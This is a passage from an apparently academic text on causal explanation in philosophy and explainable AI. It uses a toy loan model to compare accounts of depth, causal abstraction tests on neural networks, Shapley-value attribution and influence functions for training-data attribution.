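Angela Potochnik objects that scientists do not seem to require cohesion. Ecologists use the same Lotka-Volterra equations for many different predators and their prey. Lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies have little in common physically, but ecologists seem satisfied with their explanations. Strevens can reply that ecologists take the underlying mechanisms for granted, and that their explanations would be deeper if they described those mechanisms.

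Removing so much also leaves the missed payment out of the explanation of the loan model's refusal. The missed payment made no difference to the refusal, but the applicant needs to know about it to understand why paying off the debt would have achieved nothing.

Brad Weslake (2010) defends abstract explanations for a different reason. He thinks a high-level explanation can be deeper because it applies to more possible systems, including some that the laws of physics rule out. By this reasoning, D might be deeper than the first lender's full equations because it is also true of the second lender's model. Hitchcock and Woodward would disagree, because learning that another lender follows the same rule adds nothing to our understanding of what this refusal depended on.

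Woodward has also tried to make room for high-level explanations. He suggests that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that we should describe it in as much detail as matters to the effect and no more. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. Woodward thinks it is better to say the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

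Franklin-Hall replies that his definition does not support this preference. The definition requires each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. "Scarlet rather than cyan" meets this requirement, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. C has the same form, since it pairs an income of 30 with a refusal and an income of 35 with a loan.

One could add a requirement that the values of the cause cover every way the effect might come about. This rules out "scarlet rather than cyan", but it also rules out "red", because the pigeon might peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. The best explanation would then be that the pigeon saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, and so on, which no scientist would accept. The equivalent for the loan would be "your application was one of those that score below 25", which covers every possible refusal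 but tells the applicant almost nothing. Franklin-Hall also considers a preference for causes that work under more background conditions, but we can get around this by including the necessary conditions in the description of the cause.

She concludes that Woodward must restrict which variables an explanation can use. One option is to allow only variables that correspond to natural divisions in the world, but Woodward wants to avoid such metaphysical commitments. Another, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can actually manipulate. This would favor income and debt over c for an applicant, but perhaps not for an engineer at the bank.

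In 2021 Woodward described how details that affect an outcome can become irrelevant once we know the value of a coarser variable. For example, if we know the temperature and pressure of a gas, further facts about its molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behavior. Similarly, if we know the applicant's income and that the penalties add up to 10, the decision is the same whether c and b are 10 and 0 or 2 and 8.

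This seems the most practical of these proposals, because we can often check by calculation or experiment whether a detail still matters. It also makes a detail's relevance depend on what we want to explain. The split between c and b doesn't matter to the decision once we know the total, but it determines whether the debt or the missed payment caused the refusal.

### How people judge causes and explanations

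Philosophers often support these positions by appealing to what seems explanatory. In 1989 Woodward warned that their intuitions about statistical examples came largely from reading other philosophers. Psychologists have tested some of the same ideas on people outside philosophy.

Tania Lombrozo, in *Causal-Explanatory Pluralism* (2010), compared how dependence and physical connection affect people's causal judgments. The scenarios involved people, artifacts and biological traits. In some versions the events served a goal or function, and in others they resulted from a mechanism. Participants' judgments followed dependence and were relatively insensitive to physical connection when the events served a goal or function, but both mattered when the events resulted from a mechanism. This suggests that our ordinary idea of a cause includes something of both Salmon's account and Lewis's.

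Nadya Vasilyeva, Thomas Blanchard and Lombrozo tested a preference closer to Woodward's in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (2018). In the first of three experiments, people were more willing to accept causal and explanatory claims when the relationship held across different background circumstances, even when its overall strength was the same. In the second, they found that this was not because people preferred generalizations that actually apply more widely. Hitchcock and Woodward likewise distinguish the depth of a generalization from the number of things it applies to.

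For Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation that holds under different background conditions is deeper than a rival only when it does so because it includes variables that the rival leaves out.

Such experiments matter most for accounts meant to describe how people explain things. Strevens says that his account is descriptive, so regular acceptance of explanations that it rejects would count against it. Salmon's theory of causal processes is about the physical world, so a survey could not refute it. A survey also could not show that an explanation is correct. Even if most applicants were satisfied to hear that their form number was unlucky, the bank would still have refused them because of something else.

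## Whether a computation has causes

The ranking of the four clerks' explanations assumed that the steps of a calculation can be causes and effects, which not everyone accepts. A trained model is a mathematical function, an abstract object in which nothing happens. But when the bank uses the model, a chip carries out the calculation physically, with currents flowing through its circuits. An explanation of the model's output could be about the function or about this physical process.

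### The case for mathematical explanation

In 2021 Adrian Erasmus and two colleagues applied Salmon's vocabulary to a network that classifies mammograms, describing the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. Buijsman's *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026) gives two reasons for rejecting this. First, training fits a function to data, and people who ask for an explanation of a model want to know how that function behaves, not how a chip calculates it. Second, a model is a piece of software, and several philosophers hold that software is an abstract specification that machines can carry out. If a faulty chip gives the wrong answer, we blame the chip and don't say that the model has changed. Buijsman concludes that, strictly speaking, there are causes in each run of a model but none in the model itself.

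Buijsman still thinks we can explain a model's outputs, because they depend on its inputs. But this dependence is mathematically necessary. Given the loan model's weights, our applicant's entries could not have produced any score but 20, just as 2 + 2 could not be 5. To make sense of suppositions that contradict mathematics, he borrows an extension of Lewis's method that adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by similarity. He also removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a model's inputs, training data or internal parts can still meet them.

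The direction of explanation is harder to recover. The loan model's rule S = I − c − b can also be written I = S + c + b, which brings back the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. Some philosophers reply that many different inputs could lead to the same output, so there is no definite counterfactual from output to input. Buijsman agrees with the philosopher Marc Lange that this reply fails. Some programs search for the smallest change to an application that would secure a loan. This search can have a single answer once we specify how to measure "smallest".

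Buijsman's own solution relies on the order of execution. Any run must compute c before S, and overwriting S during the run does not change the applicant's income. This gives the right direction, but it depends on the physical runs he had set aside.

His case is stronger for explanations that do not concern a particular run. For example, a theorem from 2016 shows that three common measures of fairness between groups conflict except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal base rates. If a bank's model satisfies one measure and fails another, the theorem explains why, regardless of which machine the bank uses or the order in which the machine works.

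### What each account needs from a computation

In Salmon's later theory, a causal process has to transmit a conserved quantity. Charge moving through a circuit qualifies, but the activation a = 10 does not, because a number has no charge or energy. One chip might store a digit as a high voltage and another might store the same digit as a low one. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, therefore calls talk of causal processes in a network "purely analogical". He adds that nobody could match the processes in the hardware with the network's operations. This second claim seems too strong, since engineers design chips so that certain voltages stand for certain digits. But his main point holds. On Salmon's account, two banks that ran the same loan model on different chips would need different explanations, unless we could treat the whole computer as a single unit, as Salmon eventually allowed for a gas.

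Lewis requires causes and effects to be distinct events, so that neither implies the other. In the mathematical function, a debt of 20 implies that a is 10, so the two are not distinct. In a run, the machine stores 20 in one place and later stores 10 in another. These events are distinct, and a small miracle such as a flipped digit could prevent the second without changing the first. Lewis's account can therefore apply to the run, though not to every pair of facts about it. A score of 20 can cause the machine to record a refusal, but it can't cause the score to be below 25, because being 20 implies being below 25.

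Woodward's account requires variables that someone can set separately. An engineer at the bank can overwrite c and leave a alone, as long as the program stores them in different places. But suppose the software that prepares the model for the chip merges both penalties into one operation, max(0, D − 10, 8M). Then there is no b to hold at zero, so the debt no longer counts as an actual cause of our applicant's refusal, even though the model still computes the same function.

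### The interventionist reply

Philosophers of mind have had a similar argument about whether thoughts cause anything if the brain is a kind of computer. On a common view, computers respond to the shapes of symbols and not to their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* illustrates the resulting worry with a car's shadow, which moves in a regular way even though its position at one moment doesn't affect its position at the next. Perhaps meanings also have no effect. One could say the same about activations, since a chip responds to voltages.

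Michael Rescorla answered the worry about meaning in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012) with an interventionist theory of causal relevance. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (2018), he applied the same approach to scientific psychology. He thinks scientific psychology explains behavior by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed someone's psychological state. In the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models*, he adds that mechanical detail can even make an explanation worse. Someone who wants to know why inflation was high learns nothing from the gears in the presses that print banknotes. By Rescorla's standard, c is a cause of the loan model's score because overwriting c changes the score, and the explanation need not mention the voltages.

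In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) likewise treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation and, like Woodward, describe a computation with structural equations. They also accept that any precise claim about what a physical system computes has to start from a mathematical description of that system. They are closer to Buijsman than they first appear, because both use the same equations to answer the same what-if questions and disagree mainly about whether to call the dependence causal.

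The causal reading seems better for the loan, because we are explaining a refusal that happened on a particular day. Suppose a memory fault had changed another applicant's score from 26 to 18, and the bank had refused the loan as a result. The function gives that applicant a loan, so nothing about the function could explain the refusal. Buijsman could reply that the fault explains what the chip did and not what the model did, but the applicant asked why the bank refused the loan.

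### Causal abstraction

If a computation has causes, we still need to know when a simple description of it is correct. A network may have millions of activations, while the algorithm that a researcher thinks it follows has only a few steps. *Causal abstraction* is a relation in which a simpler causal model matches a detailed one under corresponding interventions. Geiger and colleagues define it using the following parts:

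1. A low-level model L contains the network's activations and the rules that compute them.
2. A high-level model H contains the variables and rules of the simpler algorithm.
3. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a second map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H.
4. The two models agree if τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers. Here Run(Lᵢ) is the state that L reaches after intervention i.

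We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where in the network each high-level variable is. A *constructive* abstraction does show this, because it assigns each high-level variable its own non-overlapping group of low-level variables and translates each group separately. Some low-level variables may be left over.

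Clerk D's rule is a constructive abstraction of the loan model. Its single penalty, P = max(0, D − 10, 8M), corresponds to the group {b, c} through P = b + c. The rule is also an abstraction of the second lender's model. Interventions at this level replace the whole group, so we can't use the rule to work out what would happen if only b changed. Clerk D's rule therefore leaves out whether the debt or the missed payment caused the refusal.

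### The interchange test

Researchers usually check for causal abstraction with an *interchange intervention*, which places a value from one run into another. They choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. They run the network on the source and record the activations in one group, then run it on the base and overwrite that group's activations with the recorded ones. They make the matching change in the high-level model and compare the outputs.

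Geiger and colleagues illustrate causal abstraction with a small logic circuit. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same and 0 if they differ, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are the same. Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a version of this task with pairs of objects.

A simplified version of their network does the same task with different steps. Its first layer computes four activations from the inputs x₁ to x₄:

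- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The later layers compute y, the absolute difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. We read y = 0 as C = 1 and any other value as C = 0. We hypothesize that B₁ corresponds to the group {h₁, h₂}, with B₁ = 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal. To test this, we replace the values of h₁ and h₂ in the base run with those from the source run.

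| | Base | Source | Base with h₁ and h₂ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit's B₁, B₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Circuit's C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swap changed both answers, and they still match in the last column. But one match is weak evidence, because this swap would also have worked if we had supposed that B₁ corresponds to h₁ alone. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source. The group {h₁, h₂} gives the right answer for all 256, while h₁ alone does so for only 168, or about 66 percent. This percentage is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Since C has only two values, guessing would score about 50 percent.

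Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work on a network trained for a version of this task, Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of activations that matched the circuit. They found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of the old ones. A method called *distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation by training, adjusting it until the network's outputs after each swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

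### When any network matches any algorithm

The test may be too easy to pass if we can choose any map we like. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection to theories of computation decades ago. *Computation in Context* (2024) reconstructs it in two steps: physical systems perform every computation, so saying that a system computes something is trivial. Philosophers such as David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. Causal abstraction makes this requirement exact, but a new form of the objection applies to it.

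Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, for interventions that use values from actual runs, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
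3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps to fit.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, whatever method the network uses.

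The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They first used a small network trained on a version of the task above, with lists of four numbers instead of single digits. Agreement with the circuit fell substantially in the third layer when they used rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer when they used more flexible, non-linear maps. They then tried an untrained network with random weights and still reached over 80 percent agreement. For another algorithm, which starts by copying the first input, even the flexible maps stayed at about 50 percent, probably because they were not flexible enough.

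Their second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to pick one. They tested models with 31 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100 percent on untrained models of every size, even though untrained models don't meet the fifth assumption. It makes no sense to explain an untrained model's output by an algorithm it can't use to get the right answer, so a perfect score on this test isn't enough for an explanation.

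### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, as most researchers already do. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. But this restriction relies on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly, and researchers have trained small networks that store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because we may miss real steps in the calculation if we allow only linear maps, and can find steps that are not there if we allow any map.

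Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find steps that are not there. They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that the model has a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but slightly more flexible linear maps found one that did well on this test. The map had combined two unrelated directions in the space of activations, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without, and one that raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both directions from the layer, the model still added correctly 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 99.1 percent before. They note that models can sometimes make up for missing parts, so this is strong evidence,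 but not proof, that the model does not use the directions. They also prove that rotations can make the same mistake under stricter conditions.

One of Woodward's conditions for an intervention on X is that it must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses X. If X is the model's record of whether there is a carry, the swap breaks this condition, because it changes the answer through the other direction. If X is instead the combination of the two directions, the swap is a proper intervention on X, but there is no reason to call X "the carry".

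*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards. Researchers can require groups that do not overlap, penalize maps that ignore real influences, and intervene on several variables at once. These safeguards "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

Another proposal is to allow only maps that pick out natural parts of a system. Geiger and colleagues object that this restriction would need a justification from outside interventionism, which is concerned with control and what-if questions. Even a contrived map gives complete control over the network in the high-level model's terms. They illustrate this with a second circuit, which computes B₁ and then gets the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It never computes B₂, but we can define B₂ as 1 whenever B₁ equals the final answer. The second circuit then matches the first,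 although to set B₁ to 0 we have to replace two of the second circuit's rules at once.

They accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, but deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with new inputs. Woodward's account gives a basis for this restriction. Giving the same model a new input is an intervention, so a map that fails on new inputs has little invariance and supports only a shallow explanation. In one of the 2025 experiments, a flexible map learned from sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names.

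The restriction is still a matter of degree, because the maps in both studies worked on some examples that the researchers had held back. The false carry variable passed when tested on new sums, and only removing the two directions exposed it.

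## Scoring inputs and training examples

Researchers can explain a model's output without examining its internal steps. They score each candidate cause by estimating how the output would have differed if that cause had been different. The candidates can be inputs, such as the entries on an application form, or the past cases from which the model learned.

### Gradients and Shapley values

The simplest score for an input is its *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. For our applicant, the penalty for debt (10) exceeds the penalty for one missed payment (8), so after small changes the score is still S = I − (D − 10). The gradient of the score is 1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for missed payments. An extra thousand of debt would lower the applicant's score by one point. The gradient of the yes-or-no decision is zero for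 every input, because no tiny change can raise the score from 20 to 25.

A zero gradient can be misleading, since a second missed payment would have cut the score to 14. Many methods capture larger changes by comparing the applicant with a reference case called a *baseline*. Suppose the baseline has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. It scores 30, so the drop to explain is 10 points.

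The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. To apply it to a model, we start from the baseline, switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. We then average over every possible order of switching. For input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

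Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set T of inputs that does not include i. The term v(T) is the output when the inputs in T have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before i.

In our case only two orders matter, because the applicant's income matches the baseline and the form number has no effect. If we switch the debt first, the score falls from 30 to 20 and switching the missed payment doesn't change it further, so debt gets −10 and the missed payment gets 0. If we switch the missed payment first, the score falls to 22 and then to 20, so the missed payment gets −8 and debt gets −2. The averages are −6 for debt and −4 for the missed payment. Whichever input we switch first changes the decision from approval to refusal, so each gets −1/2 for the decision.

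Another popular method, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. If we let the number of missed payments take fractional values, the debt penalty is the larger one along the whole line, so debt gets the full −10.

| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, score | 0 | −10 | 0 |
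| Shapley value, score | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Shapley value, decision | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The gradient describes how our applicant's score would respond to a change in an input, but only a small one. The Shapley value averages the effects of several changes, some of which apply to other people. If our applicant's debt had been 10 and nothing else had changed, the score would have been 2 points higher. For someone who has missed no payments, the same change in debt would raise the score by 10 points. The average is 6 points, but nobody's score would change by that much if their debt moved between these two amounts. A clean payment record would have left our applicant's score at 20, even though the share of −4 for missed payments suggests it would have helped.

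Like Lewis's contrasts, the baseline sets what we compare the outcome with. If we raise the baseline income to 40, income's Shapley share of the decision changes from 0 to −2/3, and the shares for debt and the missed payment become −1/6 each. An explanation that gives the shares without the baseline is therefore incomplete.

None of these methods can distinguish an actual cause from a preempted backup. The debt caused our applicant's refusal, and the missed payment caused the refusal by the second lender. But the two lenders' models give the same output for every input, so every method scores each input the same in both.

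### What it means to remove an input

Many users of Shapley values compare the applicant with the average over a whole population instead of a single baseline case. They then need a rule for the inputs they have not yet switched to the applicant's values. They can *condition*, which means averaging the output over people who share the values already switched. Or they can *intervene*, which means inserting those values and drawing the remaining inputs from the whole population, even if the combination is rare.

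*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening with a model that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first. The two inputs always match, and each value is equally common. The average output is therefore 1/2, so when both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above average, and this difference is divided between the inputs as credit. If we condition, learning that the second input is 1 tells us that the first is 1 too, so each gets 1/4. If we intervene, setting the second input doesn't change the output, so the first gets 1/2 and the second gets 0.

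Conditioning thus gives credit to an input that the model ignores. If incomes fell as form numbers rose, for example, it would attribute part of our applicant's refusal to the form number. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP software in 2017, justified it by conditioning. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they approximated them with the unconditional averages that intervening requires. Janzing and colleagues reject the justification but think the unconditional averages are the right ones to use, and they warned against "improving" the software by conditioning more accurately.

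They distinguish a fact about a person from the number entered into the model. We can change one number and leave the others alone, even if the facts behind them are connected. So to explain the algorithm, we only need to know that its inputs cause its output, not how income, debt and missed payments affect each other in people's lives.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also want to intervene, but on the facts. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Suppose it subtracts 10 rentals for each degree below the yearly average, that winter days are normally 8 degrees below average, and that today, a winter day, is only 2 degrees below. The model then predicts 20 rentals below average. Janzing's method attributes this whole shortfall to temperature, as it would on an autumn day with the same temperature.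 The *causal Shapley value* gives −40 to the season and +20 to the temperature, because the season affects the temperature and today is warm for winter.

The season's share is entirely an *indirect effect*, since the season affects the prediction only through the temperature. The share is −40 because the method averages over two orders. If we set the season first, it lowers the expected temperature by 8 degrees and the prediction by 80 rentals. If we set the temperature first, setting the season doesn't change the prediction. Heskes and colleagues also consider counting only the first order, which would give the season −80 and the temperature +60. They suggest that this may be closer to how people assign credit in a chain of events, where people tend to favor the root cause.

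This method also differs from conditioning. If a model predicts hotel bookings from the season and ignores the temperature, conditioning still gives the temperature some credit for the prediction, because a warm day is a sign of summer. Causal Shapley values give it none, because heating the air would not change the season.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether to explain the model or the world it describes, and less about causation. Janzing's method suits explaining why the bank refused the applicant. Someone advising the applicant on what to change in their life may need the other method, since a higher income might also reduce the applicant's debt. But that method requires a causal model of people's finances, and any mistakes in that causal model will affect the scores.

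### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using an input's score to predict how changing the input would change the output can be no better than guessing. Yet people often read a positive score as meaning that raising the input would raise the output, and a score near zero as meaning that the input has no effect. One analysis of clinical trials, for example, took near-zero Shapley values to show that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to patients' survival.

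Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which Shapley values and integrated gradients both have. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get alone. Suppose a user wants to tell apart two ways the output might respond as one input varies near the applicant's value, such as rising and falling. The user applies some test to the scores. Its *specificity* is the probability of correctly accepting the first possibility when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly choosing the second, both in the worst case over all the models allowed. The theorem states:

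specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who tosses a coin achieves 1/2 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighborhood the user cares about. Second, the possible models must include combinations of every behavior inside the neighborhood with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

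A model with a single input, debt, shows why the result holds. Suppose its output is 30 at the baseline debt of 10 thousand and 20 at the applicant's debt of 20 thousand. Completeness then requires debt's score to be −10, whatever the model outputs in between. In one model, the output could fall steadily by one point per thousand. In another, it could fall to 15 at a debt of 15 thousand and then climb back to 20. If the applicant borrowed slightly more, the output would fall in the first model and rise in the second. By changing a model only far from the applicant's debt, we can give debt any score without affecting the model's outputs near the applicant's debt.

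A worst-case result may not matter for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They then measured how well each method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

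Several approaches still work despite the theorem. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and most methods are reliable if the model is linear. A Shapley value is still a correct share of the difference from the baseline. We can also change an input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that when testing ten pixels of a possible watermark on a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

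*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers another solution, which is to score groups of inputs. It proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. If we treat our applicant's debt and missed payment as a group, the group gets −10 in any order. This score is accurate, but it no longer separates the effect of the debt from that of the missed payment.

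### Whether all these methods pose causal questions

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He sorts its methods by six questions, two each about the data, how the model works and particular decisions, and says that all six are causal. He also argues that explanations can be compared with a correct answer, the true causal model of the system. Researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of such an answer, but Karimi thinks they have made too little effort to find it.

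He supports this with two theorems, that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions and that any other causal model gets at least one wrong. Neither theorem proves much. The first is nearly true by definition, because he defines a correct answer as whatever the true causal model implies. For the second, he assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is almost the conclusion itself. Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and says the theorems define an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers approximate without ever having it.

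Karimi's main claim is right about the methods in this section. A gradient or a Shapley value describes how the output changes when someone changes the inputs, and the dispute over conditioning arose because people had not said which changes they meant. But knowing the true causal model is not enough to choose a score. We know every equation of the loan model, and debt's score can still be −1, −6 or −10. To choose one, we have to decide what we want to know. He accepts part of this, saying that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's aim, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

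Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, are more cautious. They argue that the changes SHAP makes to inputs do not generally establish causal relations for the user, though they can suggest causes for experiments to confirm. They also think different purposes call for different kinds of explanation, some of which do not describe causes. Their caution is justified for causes in the world, but changing an input and running the model again is an experiment on the model itself.

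### Training examples as earlier causes

Lewis's causal history of a refusal includes the application form, the model's weights and the training examples that those weights depended on. *Training-data attribution* scores each example by its contribution to an output. The natural test is *leave-one-out*, which means removing an example, training the model again and seeing what changes. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, but repeating it for millions of examples would take far too much computation.

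*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive the formula in two steps. They first estimate how the weights w would shift if example z counted slightly less in training, and extend that shift in a straight line until z counts for nothing. They then estimate how this shift would change the output f. The result is:

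change in f without z ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w)

N is the number of examples, and ℓ(z, w) is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model does on z. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the loss on z changes with each weight, and ∇f describes how the output changes. H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. If the average loss curves gently, removing one example can move the weights a long way.

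We chose the loan model's weights by hand, but suppose the bank had learned the penalty of 8 points per missed payment from five past borrowers. Their missed payments cost the bank 4, 4, 4, 14 and 14, and training sets the penalty w to the average, which minimizes the mean of ½(w − cost)². A new applicant has an income of 31, no debt and one missed payment, so the score is 31 − 8 = 23 and the bank refuses the loan. To estimate the effect of leaving out one of the borrowers who cost 14, we put ∇ℓ = 8 − 14 = −6, H = 1 and ∇f = −1 into the formula, which predicts that the score would rise by 6/5 = 1.2. Actually leaving that borrower out lowers the penalty to 26/4 = 6.5 and raises the score by 1.5.

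The estimate is fairly close because this example meets the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that training ends at a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. The Hessian of a large network is also too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the calculation enough to score 3.8 million examples for a model with 70 billion weights.

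### Tests against retraining

A further problem is that training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how removing an example changes the range of models that training might produce. In one small experiment, the example that most changed the average prediction was not the one that most changed the range. Removing a neighboring example barely moved the average but made the predictions much more variable.

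Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the random choices instead, so they can ask how one particular model would have turned out. This fits Lewis's account better, since we want to explain a refusal by the model the bank actually used. They also compute the influence function exactly, by working backwards through every step of training. To test their method, they remove random sets of examples, retrain, and compare the predicted losses with the real ones.

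When the researchers removed 1 percent of the examples, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions worsened as the researchers removed more data, up to 20 percent. For each output it explains, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects, and many standard training procedures need adjusting to meet this condition.

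These results suggest that the idea behind influence functions is sound and that the usual approximations are the weak point. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the approximations differently. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or support a certain fact. For the cases that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. For phrases such as "there are few cars", the best method reached 86 percent. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", it reached only 30 percent, although a keyword search reached 100 percent. For facts, no method did better than 35 percent.

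A sentence from outside the removed set can still be a cause. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to use "himself" correctly. But for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Taking out the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on facts that Wikipedia covered well, so the models had apparently learned many of their correct answers from other evidence.

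### Near-duplicates

The two borrowers who cost 14 show why leave-one-out scores can fail. If either one is removed, the new applicant's score is 24.5 and the bank still refuses the loan. If both are removed, the penalty is 4, the score is 27 and the bank grants it. The refusal depends on the pair but on neither borrower alone. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition still counts each borrower as a cause, just as it counts each of two stones that hit a bottle together. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing one example takes away only the information unique to it, while similar examples preserve the rest.

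Adding up the individual scores does not solve this. For the two borrowers, the formula predicts a total rise of 2.4 points, but the real rise is 4. Heo and colleagues note that such sums tend to be too low when we remove similar examples and too high when we add them, since a second near-duplicate adds little that is new. For each pair of examples, they add a term that measures how similarly the two affect the output. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected sums predicted the results of removing groups and retraining much better than simple sums did.

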